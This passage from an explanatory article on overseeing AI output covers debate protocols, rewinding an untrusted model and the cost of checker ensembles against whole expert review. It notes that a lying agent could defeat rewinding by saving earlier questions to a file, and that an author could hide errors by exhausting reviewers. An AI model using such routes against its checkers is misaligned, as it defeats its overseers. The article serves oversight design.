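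The result for honest provers depends on the stability assumption. Under this assumption, if each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. Changing the verdict would require overturning 17 of the 66, or about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. If a claim instead requires all of 20 sub-claims to be true, one error is enough to change the verdict, so ρ is 20.

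The method needs stability only to accept true claims. If an argument is too unstable, the prover loses even if the argument is correct, so the method risks rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when people make uncertain judgments about each item. They suggest having models prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and using their method for the rest.

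The theorem's history shows why checking matters. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong, and three researchers who were not original authors found and corrected the error.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Several of the same researchers proposed a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). The first model splits the claim and answers every sub-claim. The second model doesn't need to know which answers are right. It measures how sensitive the argument is, and the first model loses if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, the second model picks a sub-claim at random, with more important ones more likely to be picked, and the first model must split that one in turn.

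Suppose the warehouse's haulage estimate is sound if the mileage is right and at least two of three carriers' quotes support it. The first model marks all four items as in order. The second assigns each item a weight, making the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the estimate has a total weight of at least 1. The mileage gets 1 and each quote gets ½, for a sum of 2.5. This sum is the argument's sensitivity, and it plays the same role as ρ.

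The second model then picks the mileage with probability 1/2.5, or 40 per cent, and each quote with probability 20 per cent. If the estimate is unsound, either the mileage is wrong or at least two quotes fail to support it. Either way, the second model has at least a 40 per cent chance of picking a bad item. For a short list, an ordinary program could do this.

Over d levels, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ for every individual claim, not just on average. If each sub-claim in the example with 99 papers splits in the same way for two more levels, the lowest level has 970,299 items, but a person judges only one of them in each run. Each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 191 runs would catch it with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

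The theorem assumes the person never makes a mistake. Small error rates add up, as they do with a long list of sub-claims. If the person made each judgment correctly 98 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent of true claims would survive all 191 judgments. That would rise to about 93 per cent if a second person rechecked every failed item.

If only 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, a single bad paper would overturn it. The sensitivity would be 50, and there would be little alternative to checking all 50 papers. The argument that the 600-digit number has no factor in any of 20 ranges also has a high sensitivity, 20, so a limit of 4 would reject it immediately. The limit would also reject this argument for a number that really is prime, so an honest model would have to find another proof.

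Li and colleagues also prove that their method is close to the best possible. If the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask people questions, any method needs roughly ρᵈ judgments to check an argument with that sensitivity. A better debate format can't get below this limit unless we know more about how people judge.

### Questioning one model from a saved state

Debate usually relies on at least one of the two models being honest. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, also October 2026) uses a single untrusted model. The method depends on being able to save the model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because it has no memory of that question.

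The method applies to a computation that consults an outside source, such as a human judge or a database, many times. The model commits to the answers it says it received and proves that they lead to its result. The checker then compares a random sample of the answers with the real source, returning the model to the same saved state before each check. The result must be robust, meaning it stays the same if up to a share ε of the answers is wrong, so a false result must rest on more than that share of wrong answers. If ε is 30 per cent, nine randomly chosen answers behind a false result would all be right at most about 4 per cent of the time.

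Guan and colleagues timed the protocol on a program that recognises handwritten digits. The program used a simple image classifier to guess the digit from six visible pixels, repeated this with up to 67 million different selections of pixels, and took a majority vote. The checker needed only 74 to 80 of these guesses, whatever the size of the program. For the largest version, the checker took about an eighth as long as running the program directly, while the model's side of the protocol took about 60 times as long as a direct run. The researchers used images for which the vote was robust. The protection against a lying model comes from the theorem.

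The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the checker doesn't reset. For example, an agent could write the earlier questions to a file and read them after each reset. The guarantee also requires the computation to take the form of a program, and few market forecasts or safety assessments do.

Researchers have tried ordinary debate with people and with language models, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention some positive results with the latter on standard data sets. The newer methods have more theory behind them than tests:

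| Method | Condition for passing true claims | Guarantee against false claims | Experiments in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | stable argument | on average | none |
| Sensitive debate | low sensitivity | for every claim | none |
| Rewinding | robust computation | for every robust computation | digit-recognition program |

All three work worst with the rule that every sub-claim must be true. They also assume that the list of sub-claims is sufficient, so they can't detect a missing premise.

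### Warning signs

An expert or her team can spot many misleading splits without running any of these protocols.

Sub-claims should be easier to judge than the claim they came from. Before the expert sees the list, she can estimate how long it would take to check the whole claim, then compare that estimate with the time she needs for the first few items. If the items are harder, the team should discard the split and ask a different decomposer, preferably one that didn't write the report, to start from the claim alone. The team should also look for a direct test of the claim, like the remainder test for primes.

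Splitting the items on a list again normally makes the list longer, but the new items should be simpler. If ten items become 100 and then 1,000 without getting easier to check, the author may be hiding an error or may not understand the argument. The team can set a maximum number of rounds of splitting in advance. An item that nobody can settle by the last round counts as unproven, and the report goes back to its author for a shorter argument. This will delay some correct work, but without a limit an author could get a claim accepted by exhausting the reviewers.

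A program can test how fragile a conclusion is by marking each sub-claim as false in turn and reapplying the combination rule. For numerical claims, it can calculate how far each figure would have to move to change the conclusion. The battery's net saving, for example, could fall about 14 per cent below the estimated $350,000 before payback reached four years. If the conclusion depends on one weak item, the expert should check that item first and see all the evidence for it, or the team can ask for a second, independent source. If it depends on every item, as in a proof, a person or a program such as Lean has to check every step.

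A list of sub-claims is also suspect if it makes the claim look more likely than it does on its own. Suppose machine checkers give each of 20 sub-claims a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that any of them is false is then at most 20 per cent, so if together they imply the claim, it should be at least 80 per cent likely. If the same checkers read only the claim and give it a 20 per cent chance, then the list lacks a premise, some sub-claims are less certain than they look, or the checkers are wrong about the claim. The team shouldn't accept or reject the claim until it knows which. It can look for a missing premise first, since that is usually quicker than rechecking 20 sub-claims.

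A model's explanation of one item may change depending on what the expert has already asked. To test for this, the team can ask each question in a fresh copy of the conversation that ends just after the list, with memory and file access switched off. This method is based on rewinding but lacks its guarantee, because a free-form explanation isn't a robust computation. Still, if two answers contradict each other, the expert knows which answers to examine.

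An expert who keeps going back to the full report to understand the sub-claims on her list may be dealing with a claim that doesn't split. She should stop using the list and read the report from the beginning.

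## What an ensemble costs against the expert time it saves

Splitting saves no expert time if the expert still reads the whole report from the beginning. Relying on a list instead saves some time but lets more errors through. To compare the two approaches, a team needs to put model runs, expert minutes and missed errors on one scale. Money is the obvious choice, although someone has to decide what a missed error costs.

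### The cost of one decision

The average cost of deciding on one output with k decomposers is

Cₖ = k × r + w × tₖ + e × Mₖ × L

Here r is the price of running one decomposer, including its share of the matching and the machine checks. The expert costs w per minute and spends tₖ minutes. A share e of outputs are wrong, the expert misses a share Mₖ of those errors, and each missed error costs L. An error the expert catches still has to be fixed, so L should include only the extra cost of finding an error later. If a fix costs $500 now and the same error would cost $2,500 after the company has acted on the report, L is $2,000.

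Take an invented case in which an expert costs $150 an hour, or $2.50 a minute. A whole check takes her 120 minutes and misses 5 per cent of errors. One decomposer costs $2 and leaves her 40 minutes of work, and each further decomposer adds $2 and 8 minutes. One output in five is wrong. The expert recognises every error that the lists expose, so Mₖ takes the miss rates worked out earlier for a shared blind spot of 10 per cent: 37, 18.1, 12.4 and 10.7 per cent for one to four decomposers. If a missed error costs $2,000, the averages per output are:

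| Check | Model runs | Expert time | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decomposer | $2 | $100 | $148 | $250 |
| Two decomposers | $4 | $120 | $72 | $196 |
| Three decomposers | $6 | $140 | $50 | $196 |
| Four decomposers | $8 | $160 | $43 | $211 |
| Whole check | $0 | $300 | $20 | $320 |

Using two or three decomposers costs about $124 less than having an expert check the whole output, even though more errors get through. With a single decomposer, the missed errors cost more than the expert's check.

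At $500 per missed error, one decomposer is cheapest at $139, followed by two at $142, and the whole check costs $305. The whole check becomes cheaper above about $11,500 per missed error, because it misses 5 per cent of errors and no number of decomposers can get below 10 per cent. Beyond that point, the errors that every decomposer misses cost more than the expert time saved.

If the expert's oversights were independent of the gaps in the lists, then above about $15,000 it would pay to have her do the whole check and also give her the lists of two decomposers. An error that is hard for models to notice may also be hard for her to notice, so the two probably aren't fully independent and the true figure is higher.

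### When another decomposer is worth its price

Another decomposer is worth adding if its run and the expert's extra minutes cost less than the loss it prevents:

r + w × (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ) < e × L × (Mₖ − Mₖ₊₁)

In the invented case, the left side is always $22. The second decomposer lowers the miss rate by 18.9 points, so it pays for itself if a missed error costs more than about $580. That threshold rises to about $1,940 for the third decomposer, about $6,470 for the fourth and more than $21,000 for the fifth, by which point the whole check is already cheaper. Each decomposer costs the same but, under the miss-rate formula, prevents only 30 per cent as much loss as the one before, so a team can stop at the first one that fails the test.

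The expert's eight minutes account for $20 of the $22. If the runs were free, the loss would still have to be about $1,760 to justify the third decomposer. If instead its new items took her four minutes, a loss of about $1,060 would be enough. Clearer wording and evidence beside each item could save her time, so they are worth more here than a cheaper model.

False rejections add a further term:

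(1 − e) × Fₖ × V

Fₖ is the share of right outputs that the procedure rejects, and V is the cost of each such rejection. If each additional decomposer raises Fₖ by one percentage point and a rejected report costs $400 to redo, the $22 rises to $25.20. Adding a third decomposer is then worthwhile only if the loss is at least about $2,220, so at a loss of $2,000 the best choice is two decomposers.

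V can be much larger when good results are rare. For a correct proof worth $20,000, one extra percentage point of false rejection costs $160 per output, more than twice what the second decomposer saves. Having a second expert recheck failed items adds only about $5 per output, if a recheck takes ten minutes and about one output in five fails.

The whole check also rejects some right outputs, so a fair comparison includes this term for both methods.

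### Other wages, error rates and blind spots

The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the loss per missed error at $2,000. The last column instead gives the loss above which the whole check is cheapest.

| What changes | Cheapest ensemble | Its cost | Whole check | Whole check wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | two or three | $196 | $320 | $11,500 |
| Expert costs $50 an hour | three | $102 | $120 | $3,400 |
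| Expert costs $300 an hour | two | $316 | $620 | $23,700 |
| 5% of outputs are wrong | one | $139 | $305 | $46,100 |
| 50% of outputs are wrong | three | $270 | $350 | $4,600 |
| No blind spot | three | $157 | $320 | never |
| 30% blind spot | two | $269 | $320 | $2,900 |
| Expert recognises 90% of exposed errors | two | $229 | $320 | $4,800 |

A higher wage makes splitting more attractive but favours fewer decomposers, because each one adds expert time. At $50 an hour, the best ensemble saves only $18 per output, and setting it up could easily cost that much. If experts are so scarce that outputs wait in a queue, w should be the hourly value of the other checking they could do, which may be well above their wage.

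The expected loss depends on the product of the error rate and the loss per error, so a 5 per cent error rate with a $2,000 loss leads to the same choice as a 20 per cent rate with a $500 loss. As models get more reliable, the best ensemble gets smaller unless people also start using the outputs for more important decisions.

The blind spot strongly affects whether to use an ensemble, but has little effect on whether to use two decomposers or three. With no blind spot, three decomposers miss 2.7 per cent of errors, which is fewer than the whole check misses, and they also cost less. With a blind spot of 30 per cent, the whole check is already better at losses of $3,000.

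The last row relaxes the most generous assumption in the case, that the expert will recognise an error when an item exposes it. The expert may well not, since Ought's judges often overlooked missing evidence even when asked whether a list was sufficient. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the American food-aid programme and includes a similar problem. Cases that the AI system flags get no ordinary review afterwards, so a reviewer who fails to correct one has no second chance. The combined system was more vulnerable to these failed corrections, which also used up review time, than to errors the AI never flagged.

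A team that can't agree on the loss from a missed error can calculate the loss at which its decision would change. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the break-even defect cost and expresses it in minutes. It is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors that get through per task. Three decomposers save 64 minutes per task and let through about 1.5 extra errors per hundred outputs, so the break-even cost is about 4,300 minutes, or 72 hours of work. Managers may find it easier to judge whether a mistake would take more than 72 hours to fix than to put a price on it. The figure leaves out the price of the runs, which is small here.

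### What the model runs cost

The $2 in the invented case is realistic for a list of sub-claims. GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. An eighty-page report has roughly 55,000 tokens, so reading it costs about 28 cents, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning and text cost another 30 cents. That leaves about $1.40 for matching the lists and for machine checks.

The machine checks can cost much more than the splitting, depending on which model reads the source. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a system that looks for peer-review comments that misstate what a scientific paper says. GPT-5.5 rewrites each comment as one to six premises without seeing the paper. Jev, a cheap model that returns only the probability that a statement is true, then checks each premise against the paper. The comment gets the score of its lowest-scoring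 premise.

The table shows results for 6,466 comments on papers about language technology. The accuracy score is the percentage chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen faulty comment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Accuracy score | Cost per comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judges the whole comment | 63.2 | $0.0217 |
| Splitting with GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 63.0 | $0.0111 |
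| Splitting with GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 63.1 | $0.0053 |
| Jev judges the whole comment | 49.9 | $0.0005 |

Splitting made the cheap checker as good as the expensive one, although neither was good. Much cheaper models could also write the premises. When three other language models did so and Kev-27B, a model that anyone can download, checked the premises, the results were within a preset margin of those from GPT-5.5 judging whole comments. This cost 6 to 17 per cent of the price of having the same three models judge whole comments, or 0.4 to 9.4 per cent of the price of having GPT-5.5 do so. Both ranges exclude the computing time for Kev-27B, which the researchers ran on their own machines.

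The saving disappears if an expensive model checks the premises, because it must reread the paper for each one. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, splitting cost 3.1 times as much as the whole judgment and was no more accurate.

Splitting also loses its advantage when the whole judgment covers all of a review's comments in one call. The whole judgment then cost 7.7 per cent of the original price and scored 67.8, while splitting cost 20 per cent and scored 69.0. The difference in scores could be due to chance. A report with many claims is more like a finished review than a single comment, so a team should compare splitting with one call that judges all the claims together.

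These differences hardly matter next to the cost of an expert's time. Going from $0.0217 to $0.0053 per comment saves less than the cost of half a second of expert time at $150 an hour. False alarms are a bigger concern. Song and colleagues examined 50 correct comments on language-technology papers that their system had wrongly marked as suspicious, and traced 29 of these mistakes to the way the comments were split into premises. In those cases a premise added something the reviewer hadn't said, referred to the wrong thing or was too vague. An expert who spent two minutes dismissing one such alarm would use up the API savings on about 300 comments.

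Checking long pieces of work costs dollars instead of cents. VeriHarness, by Zhang and colleagues, compares ten attempts at the same task. Selecting the best attempt costs $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8, and correcting that attempt costs about three times as much. These prices include discounts for text the model has recently processed. Without them, selection costs $5.40 with Gemini and $13.06 with Claude.

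Producing the ten attempts adds around $38 per task, the price of 15 minutes of the expert's time in the invented case. The researchers paid more than $100,000 for about 26,000 attempts, or nearly $4 each. An ensemble avoids this cost if its members only list what a claim depends on, but not if they redo the whole analysis.

### How long experts take to review

The largest set of measured review times comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. The experts had 14 years of experience on average. For 220 of the tasks, *GDPval* recorded how long an expert took to assess the work when first grading that task. Assessing the work took 109 minutes on average, while doing the task took 404 minutes by the experts' own estimates.

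At median wages, the review cost $86 and the task $361. The review took close to the 120 minutes of the invented case, but the wage is about $47 an hour, so the $50 row in the earlier table is the better match. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their experienced experts probably earn more than the median.

They estimated the time for a workflow in which an expert lets a model try, reviews the result, and does the task herself if the result isn't good enough:

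model time + review time + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task

GPT-5 produced better work than the human expert 39 per cent of the time. With that rate, the formula gives about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, even though GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a person. Lijo calculates that a model as fast as GPT-5 whose work never needed redoing would make the expert at most 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still have to review the work.

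If splitting halved the review to about 55 minutes, that limit would rise to nearly 7. The actual figure for GPT-5 would rise only from 1.12 to 1.32, because experts spend most of the time redoing failed work. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and as models improve, experts redo less and review takes up more of the total time, so shortening the review becomes more valuable.

The experts in these reviews ranked pieces of work against each other and explained their choices, which may take more or less time than the decision at issue here, whether to accept one claim. None of them used lists of sub-claims. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts who rated GPT-5's failures judged about 3 per cent of them catastrophic.

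Reviewing an argument can take longer than producing it with models. This happened in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), where models helped find a mathematical counterexample about AdaBoost, a machine-learning method. Review took longer mainly because the models' explanations had gaps and ambiguities. The models had already criticised the solution, but this removed only some of the false claims.

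*The Checking Problem* (2026), about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even with full review if checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as when the tool copies fields from documents. The tool is not worth using if checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. A similar comparison applies to lists. With three decomposers and a loss of $2,000, the expert in the invented case could spend up to 106 minutes on the list before the whole check became cheaper. With a loss of $10,000, the limit is 58 minutes, and she already needs 56.

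Published time savings often exclude the time spent verifying the output. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that software cut the time to label 150 interview transcripts by 94.4 per cent, from 450 minutes to the 25 a user needs to request the analyses. The calculation omits verification because human labels need it too. If verification took two minutes per transcript in both cases, the totals would be 750 and 325 minutes, and the saving would fall to 57 per cent.

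### Cheap checks and false confidence

All of these calculations favour sending more work to machines, because a model run costs far less than an expert. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) explain why this can go wrong in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, a company can safely hand a task to AI only if it can afford to check the result. Human checking is limited by the supply of experienced people and by how long it takes to learn whether a decision was right. AI checking gets cheaper as computing power grows, so checking appears to cost less and more tasks seem safe to automate.

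But a checker that fails in the same ways as the model it checks will pass that model's mistakes. The share of work that has passed a check stays high while the work gets worse, and the company can't tell from its records. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on how fast AI systems drift from what people want. They assume the multiplier is much larger than 1 and give no data for it.

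The argument does not apply to strict programs such as Lean, and it is weaker for an ensemble that only chooses what an expert sees. But a shared blind spot has the same effect on a smaller scale.

In the invented case, suppose a missed error costs $20,000 and the company believes its decomposers have no blind spot. It would choose four decomposers, expecting to pay about $200 per output instead of $500 for whole checks. If the blind spot is really 10 per cent, the true cost is $597 per output. The company would pay nearly $100 more per output than for whole checks while believing it had saved $300. It would find out only when the missed errors came to light, perhaps years later.

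Too much trust can also make a reviewer check less carefully. Lijo had an AI reviewer check another AI's briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the writer's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This was one model following explicit instructions about costs, so the result doesn't directly show how a person would behave.

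In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer who thinks the work is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 minutes overall. This assumes that an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to deal with later, and that the work contains errors often enough to need checking. Telling an expert that three models approved a list could similarly make them overestimate its reliability and lose more time than it saves.

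A machine checker's confidence can still help decide which items she reads. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this. An expert should review an item if its probability of being correct is below

1 − (chance that it is still wrong after review) − (cost of the review ÷ loss from an error)

Suppose an expert takes four minutes, or $10 of her time, to review an item, which then still has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If an error would cost $2,000, she should review the item unless the checker gives it at least a 98.5 per cent chance of being correct. If an error would cost $200, 94 per cent is enough to skip it. A single threshold would therefore waste her time on minor items or make her skip important ones. The rule works only if the checker's probabilities match how often such items turn out to be correct. If the checker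 shares the writer's mistakes, items it rates at 98.5 per cent may be correct only 90 per cent of the time, and the expert will skip some she should have read.

A company also has an incentive to check too little when others bear the loss. If a missed error costs $2,000 in total but the company pays only $500 of it, one decomposer is the company's cheapest option, at $139. Including customers' losses, the full cost is $250 with one decomposer and $196 with two. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies bear more of the loss. They also note that an expert's fee pays partly for taking responsibility for the outcome. A shorter list won't reduce that part of the fee, and an expert who has read only the list may want more for signing.

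### Measuring one's own numbers

The calculations suggest where an ensemble is likely to pay:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Whole check | takes hours of an expensive expert's time | takes a few minutes |
| Sub-claims | the expert can judge them without the full report | she keeps reopening the report |
| Missed error | costly enough to justify checking, but repairable | disastrous or irreversible |
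| Shared blind spot | measured on past errors, and small | unknown, or larger than the whole check's miss rate |
| False alarms | quick to dismiss | take as long as a real error |
| Volume | hundreds of similar outputs | a few unusual ones |

Most teams won't know how large their ensemble's blind spot is or how many expert minutes the ensemble saves. A pilot can measure both, and it makes sense to start with the part that needs little expert time.

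1. **Set the losses.** Choose one kind of output, and write down the costs of a missed error and a false rejection before seeing any results. Include losses to customers.
2. **Test the lists on old errors.** Run four decomposers on each of about 60 past outputs with known, natural errors, and estimate the miss rates and the blind spot from the errors that the lists would have exposed. At $8 of runs and ten expert minutes per output, it costs about $2,000.
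3. **Decide whether to continue.** Put the miss rates into the formula with an optimistic guess for the expert's minutes. If the whole check is still cheaper, stop here.
4. **Time the experts.** Assign the next 40 incoming outputs at random to a whole check or to the lists. Start the clock when the expert opens the first file and stop it at her verdict, including the time she spends on false alarms and on reopening the report. If review times typically vary by about 40 minutes, this is enough to detect a difference of an hour.
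5. **Recheck some verdicts.** Before anyone acts on the verdicts from the lists, have a second expert do a whole check on a random sample of both accepted and rejected outputs. This can reveal false rejections and errors that an item exposed but the first expert didn't recognise.
6. **Calculate the cost.** Use invoices for the model runs, and work out the price without discounts for repeated text as well. Then compare the totals for the two methods.

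In step 6, the team should compare total minutes, as Lijo recommends, rather than average the percentage saved on each output. Suppose a short report takes 10 minutes without a list and 15 with one, while a long report takes 200 minutes without a list and 150 with one. The average of the two percentages is a 12.5 per cent slowdown, but the experts spent 21 per cent less time in total.

Before step 2, *The Checking Problem* offers two tests that require almost no resources: run the same input three times and see whether the results agree, and check that the passages the model cites exist. A decomposer that cites nonexistent passages will waste the expert's time even if its miss rate is low.

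A pilot with 60 known errors gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If three decomposers miss 7 of them, the observed rate is 12 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 23 per cent. At $2,000 per missed error, the ensemble in the invented case would then cost between $166 and $238, which is less than the $320 whole check. At $10,000 per missed error, it would cost between $246 and $606, compared with $400 for the whole check, so the team couldn't tell from the pilot which is cheaper. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an ensemble misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors, a team would need to test it on about 60 known errors with no misses. To show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, the team would need about 300, again with no misses.

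After the pilot, the team should keep doing whole checks on a random 5 per cent of outputs, which adds about $15 per output in the invented case. It should also repeat step 2 when it changes the model that writes the outputs.
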